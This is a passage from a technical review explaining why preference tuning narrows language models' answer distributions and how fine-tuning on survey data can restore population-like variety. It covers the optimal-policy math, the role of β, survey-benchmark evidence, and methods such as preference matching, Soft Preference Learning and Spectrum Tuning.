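Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

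Now suppose a share p of the population prefers answer A to answer B. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this share gives A a lead of ln(p/(1 − p)), so the optimal policy has

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of people prefer A, the lead is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives answer A, for four reference models and two values of β:

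| Reference model gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 69% | 98.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

With a flat reference and β = 1, the policy reproduces the 60–40 split. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) explain why in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. If an annotator picks each answer in proportion to an underlying preference distribution, the exponential of the fitted reward is proportional to that distribution. They simulated an annotator who put 40% of the weight on one region of a number line and 60% on another. After about 33,000 comparisons, the reward model recovered both peaks.

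If the reference model favors A 60–40 and β = 1, the tuned policy gives A 69% of the time, because the majority's advantage counts twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward. Tuning therefore makes a reference model that already matches the population too one-sided at any value of β, though only slightly if β is large.

Smaller values of β exaggerate preferences much more. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. With a flat reference and β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Even a 51–49 preference between two synonyms becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01. This may help explain why tuned models repeat words and names that people only slightly prefer.

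Removing the KL penalty would make the loss of variety worse, even though Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to that penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a policy trained only to maximize reward would always give the majority's preferred answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it. The penalty limits this, but its single coefficient, β, controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference model.

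The last row of the table shows a different problem, which Xiao and colleagues emphasize. If the reference model almost never gives A, the policy can end up rarely giving it too, even though most people prefer it. Such imbalances seem to be common in reference models. When they drew two answers from a reference model, one was often far more probable than the other. They suspect that this is partly due to length, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text gets longer.

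### What the formula leaves out

The calculation shows that narrowing doesn't require biased annotators or a faulty reward model. But it describes the policy that fully optimizes the training objective, and real training stops before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because that policy is biased.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so a developer who rescales rewards before training can't tell from β alone how much the answers will narrow. The figures in the table are for a reward gap equal to the log odds of the vote.

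With more than two answers, even a flat reference and β = 1 may not reproduce people's first choices. In the population split evenly between the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A, all three answers get the same reward, so the policy would give each a third of the time, although nobody puts B first. The policy is then more varied than the population. This problem doesn't arise with Dumoulin and colleagues' simulated annotator, because its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

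Even a policy that matched the votes perfectly could fail to reproduce the results of an opinion survey, because people may like an answer they wouldn't give themselves.

### Evidence from surveys

Santurkar and colleagues compared base models from two companies with tuned versions on the OpinionQA questions. The tuned models matched the American public less well, and they often put more than 99% of their probability on the most common opinion.

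Sorensen and colleagues extended this comparison to GlobalOpinionQA in 2024. They averaged each model's results over five prompts and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between its answers and those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. The table shows the first two countries:

| Base model | Tuned version | Distance from Japan, base → tuned | Distance from the US, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
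| LLaMA | Alpaca | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
| LLaMA | Tulu | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.52 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Post-trained | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Post-trained | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | Post-trained | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 |

The tuned version's answers were further from the public's in every case, including all six comparisons with Germany. They also had lower entropy, meaning they were spread less evenly across the options. A set of 120 personality questions gave the same result except for GPT-3, and the researchers could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models were a matched pair.

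These distances are good evidence that tuning narrows a model's answers, but weak evidence that the base models represented public opinion accurately before tuning. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart, and every base model was further than that from both. Base models also tend to spread their probability evenly when they choose among lettered options, which alone brings their answers closer to those of a divided public.

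Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They measured calibration, which is good if answers that a model gives a 70% probability turn out to be right 70% of the time. In most of the tests, the models had to predict a particular person's choices after seeing examples of that person's earlier ones. On answers to the World Values Survey, the average calibration error changed as follows:

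| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.012 | 0.024 |

Tuning made Gemma and Qwen worse calibrated on all five datasets. But it made Llama better calibrated on four of the five, so tuning doesn't always make a model overconfident.

The same researchers compared the models' answers with known distributions on seven other datasets. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance) rose after tuning from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. Tuned models did worse in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama predicting random draws from an urn, although the researchers write that tuned models did worse on every task.

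Tuning also made the models much better at producing usable answers. In these tests, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid options, and the researchers rescaled that probability before measuring the divergence. In another experiment, each model wrote 100 answers to each of 22 open-ended tasks. When the prompt only described the task, base models averaged 5.8 different valid answers and tuned models 11.7, because most of what the base models wrote was invalid. When the prompt also included three examples, base models averaged 44.2 and tuned models 20.7, so a base model's variety is useful mainly to people who know how to prompt it.

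### Matched pairs answering in their own words

Free-text answers are a better test than lettered options. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of base and tuned models. Each model answered the 59 Pew questions about the economy 100 times, first as an unspecified participant and then as a member of each of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants.

The table shows the average error, in total variation distance, and how much two replies from the same model overlapped, measured by the word pairs in their first 25 words. An overlap of 1 means the two replies had identical sets of word pairs.

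| Model | Error, base | Error, tuned | Overlap, base | Overlap, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.017 | 0.238 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.014 | 0.142 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.020 | 0.159 |

The base model had a lower error than its tuned counterpart in all 21 comparisons, each of which tested one pair of models on the general public or one of the groups. The tuned models' replies overlapped 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' replies, even though the researchers had set the tuned models' sampling temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

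The base models had a lower error than an equal split across the options, which has an error of 0.271, in only 11 of 21 cases. By the Wasserstein distance, they beat the equal split in 20 of 21, because their misplaced answers tended to fall near the right options. Where two groups of people disagreed more, the base models' answers for those groups also tended to differ more, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. An equal split couldn't produce this pattern, so the base models had learned something about who holds which opinions.

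Some of the gap could come from differences in the prompts. Base models continued an interview transcript, while tuned models were told to simulate a participant. The comparison also covers all training after the base model, including instruction tuning, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from preference tuning, a question Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open.

### Narrower answers and shifted answers

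A model can become more one-sided without changing which answer it favors. On the Pew question about education spending, 54% of Americans chose "a top priority" and 4% chose "should not be done". A model that always says "a top priority" has narrowed but still favors the public's first choice. A model that swapped these two percentages and matched the public on the other answers would be exactly as varied as the public but would favor an answer that only 4% of Americans chose. Both changes increase the distance between the model's answers and the public's, so a researcher needs to report the entropy, which measures how varied the answers are, separately from which answers the model favors.

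Durmus and colleagues noted that the amount of preference training had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. This need not contradict the other results, because a model can narrow a great deal without changing which country it is closest to. On their question about democracy and the economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose "a strong economy". A model whose probability of choosing this answer falls from 30% to 1% becomes much more one-sided but stays closer to the Americans. Durmus and colleagues also observed that their model put most of its probability on a few options, whereas people's answers were more spread out.

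Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models moved away from the moderates and low-income people whose opinions the base models matched best, and toward liberal, wealthy and well-educated respondents. The direction of such a shift presumably depends on who wrote and judged the training answers, and on the instructions they followed. The optimal-policy formula does not determine the direction, since it would amplify a conservative majority among annotators just as much as a liberal one.

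Narrowing within groups can also exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If a model gives each group's majority opinion 95% of the time, the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 90 percentage points. The tuned models in *Emulate or Estimate?* similarly showed differences between groups about twice as large as those among people. The base models understated them, at about 70% of their real size. A developer who checks only whether a model distinguishes Democrats from Republicans might therefore mistake narrowing for a good understanding of both.

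### Majority labels

Halpern and colleagues describe the common practice of replacing split votes with the majority's choice, which removes disagreement before preference tuning begins. If people prefer answer A to answer B by 60–40, every training label then favors A, and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. In practice, training stops at a finite gap. If it stops where the reward model predicts a 95% win for A, a policy tuned with a KL penalty weight of β = 1, from a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, gives A 95% of the time.

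With majority labels, the reward model learns the same thing from a 60–40 vote as from a 95–5 vote, and changing β can't recover the difference. The developer has to keep the individual votes or use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. But majority labels can't fully explain the narrowing. Many datasets have only one vote per pair. Over many similar pairs, those votes preserve the population's proportions, yet the formula still predicts narrowing.

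### A taste for typical text

Annotators' votes may themselves favor conventional answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, cite psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They describe the reward as true usefulness plus a bonus for typical text, which they measure by the answer's log probability under a base model. If w is the weight of this bonus and the same base model serves as the reference, the optimal policy becomes

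$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + w/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The bonus matters most when several answers are equally good. Suppose the reference model produces one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without the bonus, preference tuning would keep that split. With w = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the more typical joke appears 94% of the time.

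The weight of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct, and tested whether the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability was rated more helpful. The estimated weight was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

This is good evidence that annotators favor text to which a base model assigns high probability, but the size of the effect on a trained policy is uncertain. The researchers measured the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the joke example only illustrates the mechanism. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity and organization. If base models assign higher probability to clear writing, some of the measured preference for typical text is due to its clarity.

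Typicality bias acts through the same formula used in the optimal-policy explanation, so the two explanations don't really compete. It adds a reason for a model's answers to narrow where annotators would otherwise have been indifferent between them, such as in stories and jokes.

### Instruction tuning

In principle, instruction tuning need not narrow a model's answers. The training loss rewards the model for giving answers in the proportions found in the examples, so it would learn to vary its answers if the examples reflected many people's views, but not if they were written in one house style with one accepted answer to each question.

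Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured this narrowing in Tulu 3, a family of open models with a saved copy after each stage of training. They had the 70-billion-parameter version continue poems, and used an automatic measure to score how much its continuations differed in meaning, with 0% meaning no difference. The base model scored 45.4%, the instruction-tuned model 20.8%, and the model after direct preference optimization (DPO) 10.8%. Instruction tuning accounts for 71% of the total drop in points, but each stage roughly halved the score.

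The results of Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning also contributes to the narrowing. They group Alpaca and Tulu with preference-tuned models, but both of these early models learned from example answers alone. Tulu's distance from American opinion still rose from 0.38 to 0.52, about as much as the Llama 2 and Gemma models' did.

Other researchers have found the opposite pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, repeated answers after tuning all had essentially the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the training stage that reduces variety most differs between model families. It also finds that some models' answers are more varied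 than the data they should match, which fits the improved calibration of the tuned Llama.

The content of the examples probably explains some of these differences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A developer could find and replace such stories without changing the preference objective.

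Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another possibility, that training after the base stage teaches a model to play a single character, a helpful assistant. When asked to answer as a Protestant, the model would then give an assistant's impression of a Protestant, and its answers could vary less than those of real Protestants. They acknowledge that a simpler loss of variety would explain their results equally well.

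Sampling at a higher temperature may not undo this narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts for which every option should have been equally likely. The models gave the same option more than 94% of the time, and on some prompts the gap in log probability between options was above 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve a gap of 14 to 7, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

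Models whose answers have narrowed may still be able to produce the alternatives. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several continuations with a probability for each, the variety score stayed near 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for ordinary requests. Asking this way is useful for writing poems, but users who ask an ordinary question still get the narrowed answers.

### Preference matching

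Some researchers have changed the training objective to remove the bias at its source. Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which drops the reference model from the penalty and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

The average of −ln π(y) is the policy's entropy, so this objective rewards variety directly. Repeating the earlier derivation with β = 1 and no reference term gives

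$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

For two answers with a reward gap of ln 1.5, this gives a 60–40 split regardless of the reference model. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based only on the policy's own probabilities has this property for every reward, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum.

The plain version of preference matching failed badly on real text for one of the two models tested, a small open model called OPT-1.3B. With preference matching, the model's text was unreadable. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next, was about 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

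The cause is probably the number of possible texts. OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and almost every long string of tokens is nonsense. If nonsense outnumbers sensible answers by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, sensible answers need a reward about 230 points higher to appear half the time. In standard RLHF, the reference model removes the need for such a large gap by giving nonsense almost no probability.

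Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term to answers that are likely enough under the reference model and the usual KL penalty to the rest. To test it, they drew pairs of answers and compared their relative probabilities under the policy with the preferences predicted by the reward model. The KL divergence between the two fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68).

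The improvement is partial, since a perfect match would score 0. Although the method is meant to preserve variety, the trained models' outputs had lower overall entropy than those from standard RLHF (0.79 against 1.05 for Llama). The researchers suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on answers the reference model already favors. The answers also became more than twice as long. The method trains the policy to match the reward model's preferences, so a reward model trained on majority labels would make the policy one-sided too.

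### Separate controls for variety and drift

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards variety in the policy's answers, and the other penalizes answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Standard training gives both parts the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight, α:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

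Here H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π_ref(y) over the policy's answers. For two answers, the optimal policy has

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With a 60–40 population, a 60–40 reference and β = 0.1, raising α brings the policy back toward the population:

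| α | Policy gives A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training) | 98.9% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 61% |

The remaining percentage point at α = 1 comes from the reference model, which still has a slight influence. The paper also derives a version that, like DPO, trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Raising α works like raising the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. In the paper's example, models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor. A model trained with DPO kept naming her Dr. Amelia. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 varied the names, but one story turned into fragments of computer code. A model trained with α at twice β also varied the names, and its sentences stayed mostly intact.

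In a larger test, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and it beat every other sampling method they tried in six.

Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts, and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. Standard DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps. On two multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, DPO worsened calibration compared with the model before preference tuning, while sufficiently high values of α improved it.

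None of these three tests compares the model's answers with a population's opinions. The researchers also found that the method works best between standard training and α = 1, because the quality of the text declines at high values. For the doctor stories, they used a setting at which the formula still turns a 60–40 split into about 90–10. The method can produce proportional answers in theory, but a developer who wants readable text may have to accept less proportional ones.

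Slocum and colleagues suggest that quality declines partly because some of the disagreement in the data is error. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset used for the Mistral test, and they cite a view that much of this disagreement is random noise. If a quarter of annotators prefer a false answer because they missed the mistake, a policy with a flat reference and α = 1 would give that answer a quarter of the time, while a policy trained the standard way would almost never give it. A developer might therefore want a high α for questions of taste or values and a low one for questions of fact, but would need to know what kind of disagreement each question produces.

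## Training a language model to answer as a population does

Polling organizations have published how the public divided on thousands of questions. A developer can fine-tune a policy model directly on these results, without a reward model. Fine-tuning means training an existing language model a little further on one narrow task. Training on poll results reverses much of the narrowing in answers that preference tuning causes, at least on multiple-choice questions. It is less clear how much the model learns about particular groups.

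### The recipe and its loss

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Write a prompt that names a group and gives a survey question with lettered options.
2. Run the model once and read its token probabilities for the options.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the group's actual answers and the model's probabilities.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the divergence, and repeat for many questions and groups.

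Each option adds p ln(p/q) to this loss, where p is the share of the group that chose it and q is the model's probability for it.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the World Values Survey. The prompt asks how someone from Andorra would answer the question "How interested would you say you are in politics?" The table compares the survey result with the probabilities of an imaginary model:

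| Answer | Andorrans | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very interested | 15.2% | 10% | −5.2 |
| Somewhat interested | 29.0% | 60% | +31.0 |
| Not very interested | 28.3% | 25% | −3.3 |
| Not at all interested | 27.5% | 5% | −22.5 |

The four terms of the loss are 0.063, −0.211, 0.035 and 0.469, which add up to about 0.36. The largest comes from "not at all interested", an answer to which the model gives very little probability. The model computes a raw score for each letter before turning the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is exactly the difference in the last column, so a training step lowers the score for "somewhat interested" the most and raises the score for "not at all interested" the most.

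Andorrans are divided almost evenly, so a model that gave every option 25% would have a loss of only 0.03, even with no information about Andorra.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, use the same loss, the KL divergence, because it heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to an answer that many people gave. A model they trained on the Wasserstein distance instead was about as good by that distance and worse by the KL divergence. Cao and colleagues found that the KL divergence beat three other losses. In one test, similarity to the survey was 0.881 with the KL divergence and 0.809 with cross-entropy, although training on either should lead to the same result. Something else in the training must have differed, and it may have affected the other comparisons too.

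### SubPOP

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions. The 3,229 training questions come from Pew's American Trends Panel. Each comes with the answer distributions of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans or people who earn less than $30,000, for a total of about 70,000 distributions. The other 133 questions are for testing and come from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organization runs. The researchers also tested on about 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA.

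The table shows how far the answers of the largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, are from the groups' real answers, measured by average Wasserstein distance. The last row shows how far the results move when the researchers redraw the respondents at random, which is about the smallest distance any prediction could achieve.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
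| Model with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Model after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Redrawn sample of respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Prompting takes the model 27% of the way from a blind guess to the limit set by sampling error. Fine-tuning takes it 57% of the way on OpinionQA and 64% on the GSS. Across the four models tested, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32–42% compared with the best prompt, less than the 46% reported in the paper's abstract.

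The choice of training target matters a great deal. Suh and colleagues compared three kinds of target using a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first is only the group's most common answer. The second repeats each question 50 or 100 times with one answer per copy, and each answer appears in proportion to how often people gave it. For Andorra, 100 copies would include 15 with the answer "very interested", 29 with "somewhat interested", 28 with "not very interested" and 28 with "not at all interested". The third is the full distribution of answers, known as a soft label.

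| Training target | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 single answers | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 single answers | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the most common answer hardly helps, because the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer every time. The imaginary model above already gives "somewhat interested" too often, and this target would push it from 60% toward 100%. Training on single answers works nearly as well as training on the full distribution. Rounding could explain the remaining gap, based on the figures Suh and colleagues report, although they say the gap is too large for that. The full distribution is still the better choice when it is available, since it requires one training example instead of 100.

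The developer can start from a base model or a chat model. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama 2 had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, much worse than a blind guess, because it put most of its probability on a single letter. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.109, almost the same as the fine-tuned base model's 0.106. On the GSS, the chat version remained clearly worse than the base model (0.148 against 0.121). With Llama 3, Cao and colleagues found that the chat version started far behind the base model but finished slightly ahead. A chat model's tendency to concentrate its probability on one multiple-choice answer therefore seems easy to undo, and neither starting point is reliably better.

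Fine-tuning also helped with groups missing from the training data. It closed an average of 47% of the gap between the untrained model and the sampling limit for the 22 training groups, and 43% for 23 other groups. To check that the model was using the group's name, the researchers asked it to answer as one group and compared the result with another group's answers. People with similar levels of education give similar answers. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern for six levels of education after training on only two, while the untrained model showed no such pattern.

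The gains varied by topic. For the three smaller models, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 54–67% on a survey about trust in science but by only 24–30% on one about guns. The training data included a survey on Covid, scientists and religion but none with guns as its main topic.

More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of the data gave 72–78% of the improvement from training on all of it. Extrapolating from this trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would lower one model's error from 0.096 to 0.07. SubPOP's training questions come from 53 Pew surveys, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so it would need more than 60 years to supply that much data on its own.

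### How much the model learns about each population

A model can improve by learning how people in general tend to answer surveys, without learning anything about the group in the prompt. Cao and colleagues tested for this by putting the wrong country in the prompt.

They trained seven models on 46 countries and 150 questions from the World Values Survey. For testing, they held back eight African countries, eleven middle-income countries (two of which are also in the African set) and the questions about politics. They divided the questions by topic, so close variants of the test questions were unlikely to appear in training. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. Similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

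| Test | Before training | After, wrong country named | After, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Training questions, middle-income countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, middle-income countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

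New questions are harder for the model than new countries. On new questions in the training countries, the model keeps 89% of its improvement when the prompt names a random other country (middle column). Averaged over all five tests, the seven models keep between 47% and 90% of their improvement. Much of what they learned therefore applies to any country, such as how people usually spread their answers over a four-point scale. Cao and colleagues also found that predictions varied less from country to country than people's real answers did, both before and after training.

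The obvious baseline is to give every country the average answer. Nobody knows that average in advance for a new question, but it is easy to compute for the training questions. Cao and colleagues report that the average over the training countries scored only 0.51–0.52 on these questions. This is hard to believe, because a model that answers for a random wrong country reached 0.83, and averaging should do about as well by removing the peculiarities of any single country. SubPOP's tests have no such baseline. Without a reliable one, we can't say how well either project's models capture the differences between populations.

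The improvement carried over to another organization's survey, Pew's Global Attitudes, where similarity rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the middle-income ones. But shuffling the answer options still reduced similarity from 0.881 to 0.820 for African countries on the training questions, erasing about a quarter of the gain from training. Cao and colleagues warn against using any language model, fine-tuned or not, to simulate survey results at present.

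### Estimating small groups from a partial survey

A pollster who has polled some people may want better estimates for small groups, and could fine-tune a model on these partial results. However, a model that fits them perfectly also reproduces their sampling errors. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that the pollster could just as well use the partial results directly. Earlier work rarely compared a model's estimates with those from the partial results alone.

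Distribution Shift Alignment fine-tunes the model in the usual way, then trains it in a second stage on how opinion shifts when one characteristic changes. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their satisfaction with the government from 0 to 10. One group of 400 city dwellers gives an average rating of 4.0. A rural group matched in age, sex and politics has only 12 respondents, with an average of 6.5. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the rural average has a standard error of 0.72, so it could easily be off by more than a point. But suppose many other pairs of matching groups show that rural people are about one point more satisfied, with a standard error of 0.2. Adding this shift to the city average gives a rural estimate of 5.0, with a standard error of √(0.125² + 0.2²), or 0.24.

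The method compares whole distributions of predicted ratings instead of averages. For two groups that differ in a single characteristic, it ranks each group's members by predicted rating and measures the shift between ratings at matching positions, such as the top 10%. It combines these shifts over all pairs of groups that differ only in that characteristic, applies the combined shift to one group in a pair, and trains the model to predict the result for the other. Training changes only the prediction for the smaller group, since the larger group's estimate is already stable.

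The method works well only if living in the countryside shifts opinion by a similar amount in every group. If it makes older people more satisfied and younger people less satisfied, the method moves its estimates for both groups toward the same shift, which is wrong for both. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased under strong assumptions, including that background characteristics are independent of one another. They acknowledge that real characteristics are often correlated.

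They tested the method on 20 questions from each of five surveys, using samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people to estimate the results of the full survey. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance:

| Method | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sample results, no model | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Prompting only | 0.808 | 0.951 |
| Basic fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.139 |
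| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.113 |

Prompting had six to seven times the error of the sample, and basic fine-tuning was either slightly more or slightly less accurate than it. Basic fine-tuning was more accurate than the sample for 48–63% of groups, compared with 94–99% for the new method.

Huang and colleagues calculate that their method needs 53–69% less real data for the same accuracy. If this held for a sample of 4,000, about 1,240 to 1,860 people would be enough. The reduction is in the number of people who answer a given question, not the number of questions, and the advantage almost disappears when the sample is large. It's also unclear how much of the reduction requires a language model, because the paper compares its method only with the raw sample and with other methods based on language models. It doesn't compare it with the regressions statisticians have long used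 to improve estimates for small groups by pooling information across groups.

The second stage also helped when the model had no answers to the question. Compared with basic fine-tuning, it reduced the smaller Qwen model's distance on Cao and colleagues' division of the World Values Survey by 21% for new questions, 12% for new countries and 8% when both were new. Huang and colleagues suggest that the shifts learned from one population may not apply to another.

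### Learning from individual answers

The methods described so far require data on what share of a group gave each answer. Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, requires only individual answers, so it can use many more kinds of data, including poems, chatbot preferences and random draws from numerical distributions. The researchers collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources.

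Each training example begins with a description of the task, followed by several input-output pairs in random order. For survey data, the inputs are questions and the outputs are one person's answers. The model reads the whole example, but the loss is calculated only on the outputs. When it predicts the first answer, it has only the description and the question to go on, so it minimizes its expected loss by giving each possible answer the probability that people who fit the description choose it. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones. For example, if a respondent says that religion is very important to her, the model should raise the probability that she prays every day. In one-fifth of the examples, the training algorithm leaves out the description, and the model has to infer the task from the answers.

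The SubPOP comparison showed that single answers can teach a model the right proportions. But a model trained repeatedly on the same answers may memorize them, so Sorensen and colleagues train for only one pass through the data.

The Spectrum-tuned models were then tested against known distributions on seven datasets they had not seen in training. In 21 comparisons with the base models, they did better in 10, about the same in 10 and worse in one. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, while Qwen's barely changed. The gains over base models were modest, but ordinary tuning had made the match much worse. The Spectrum-tuned models also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models, so they combine the variety of a base model with much of a chat model's ability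 to follow a description.

Further tests show which parts of the method matter for matching a distribution. Averaged over models and datasets, the divergence was 0.083 for the base models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. It was 0.067 with a loss on the first answer only and 0.103 with a loss on the last answer only. Models apparently learn the proportions from practice at answering without any examples. With a tenth of the training data, the divergence was 0.086, no better than without training.

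On standard tests of ability, the resulting models perform about as well as base models and worse than ordinary tuned models. They also often ignore instructions about answer length, so they are not replacements for a chatbot. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

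### From one topic to another, and from letters to sentences

Jo studied how well this kind of training generalizes, using a version of Llama 3.2 with only 1 billion parameters. After training on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, the model's average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on those questions and to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. The small gap suggests that the model did not simply memorize survey results.

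However, a much simpler change, adjusting the untrained model's temperature, reduced the average distance to 0.17, which was over half of the improvement. This adjustment only corrects the model's tendency to put too much probability on one letter and adds no information about politics or religion.

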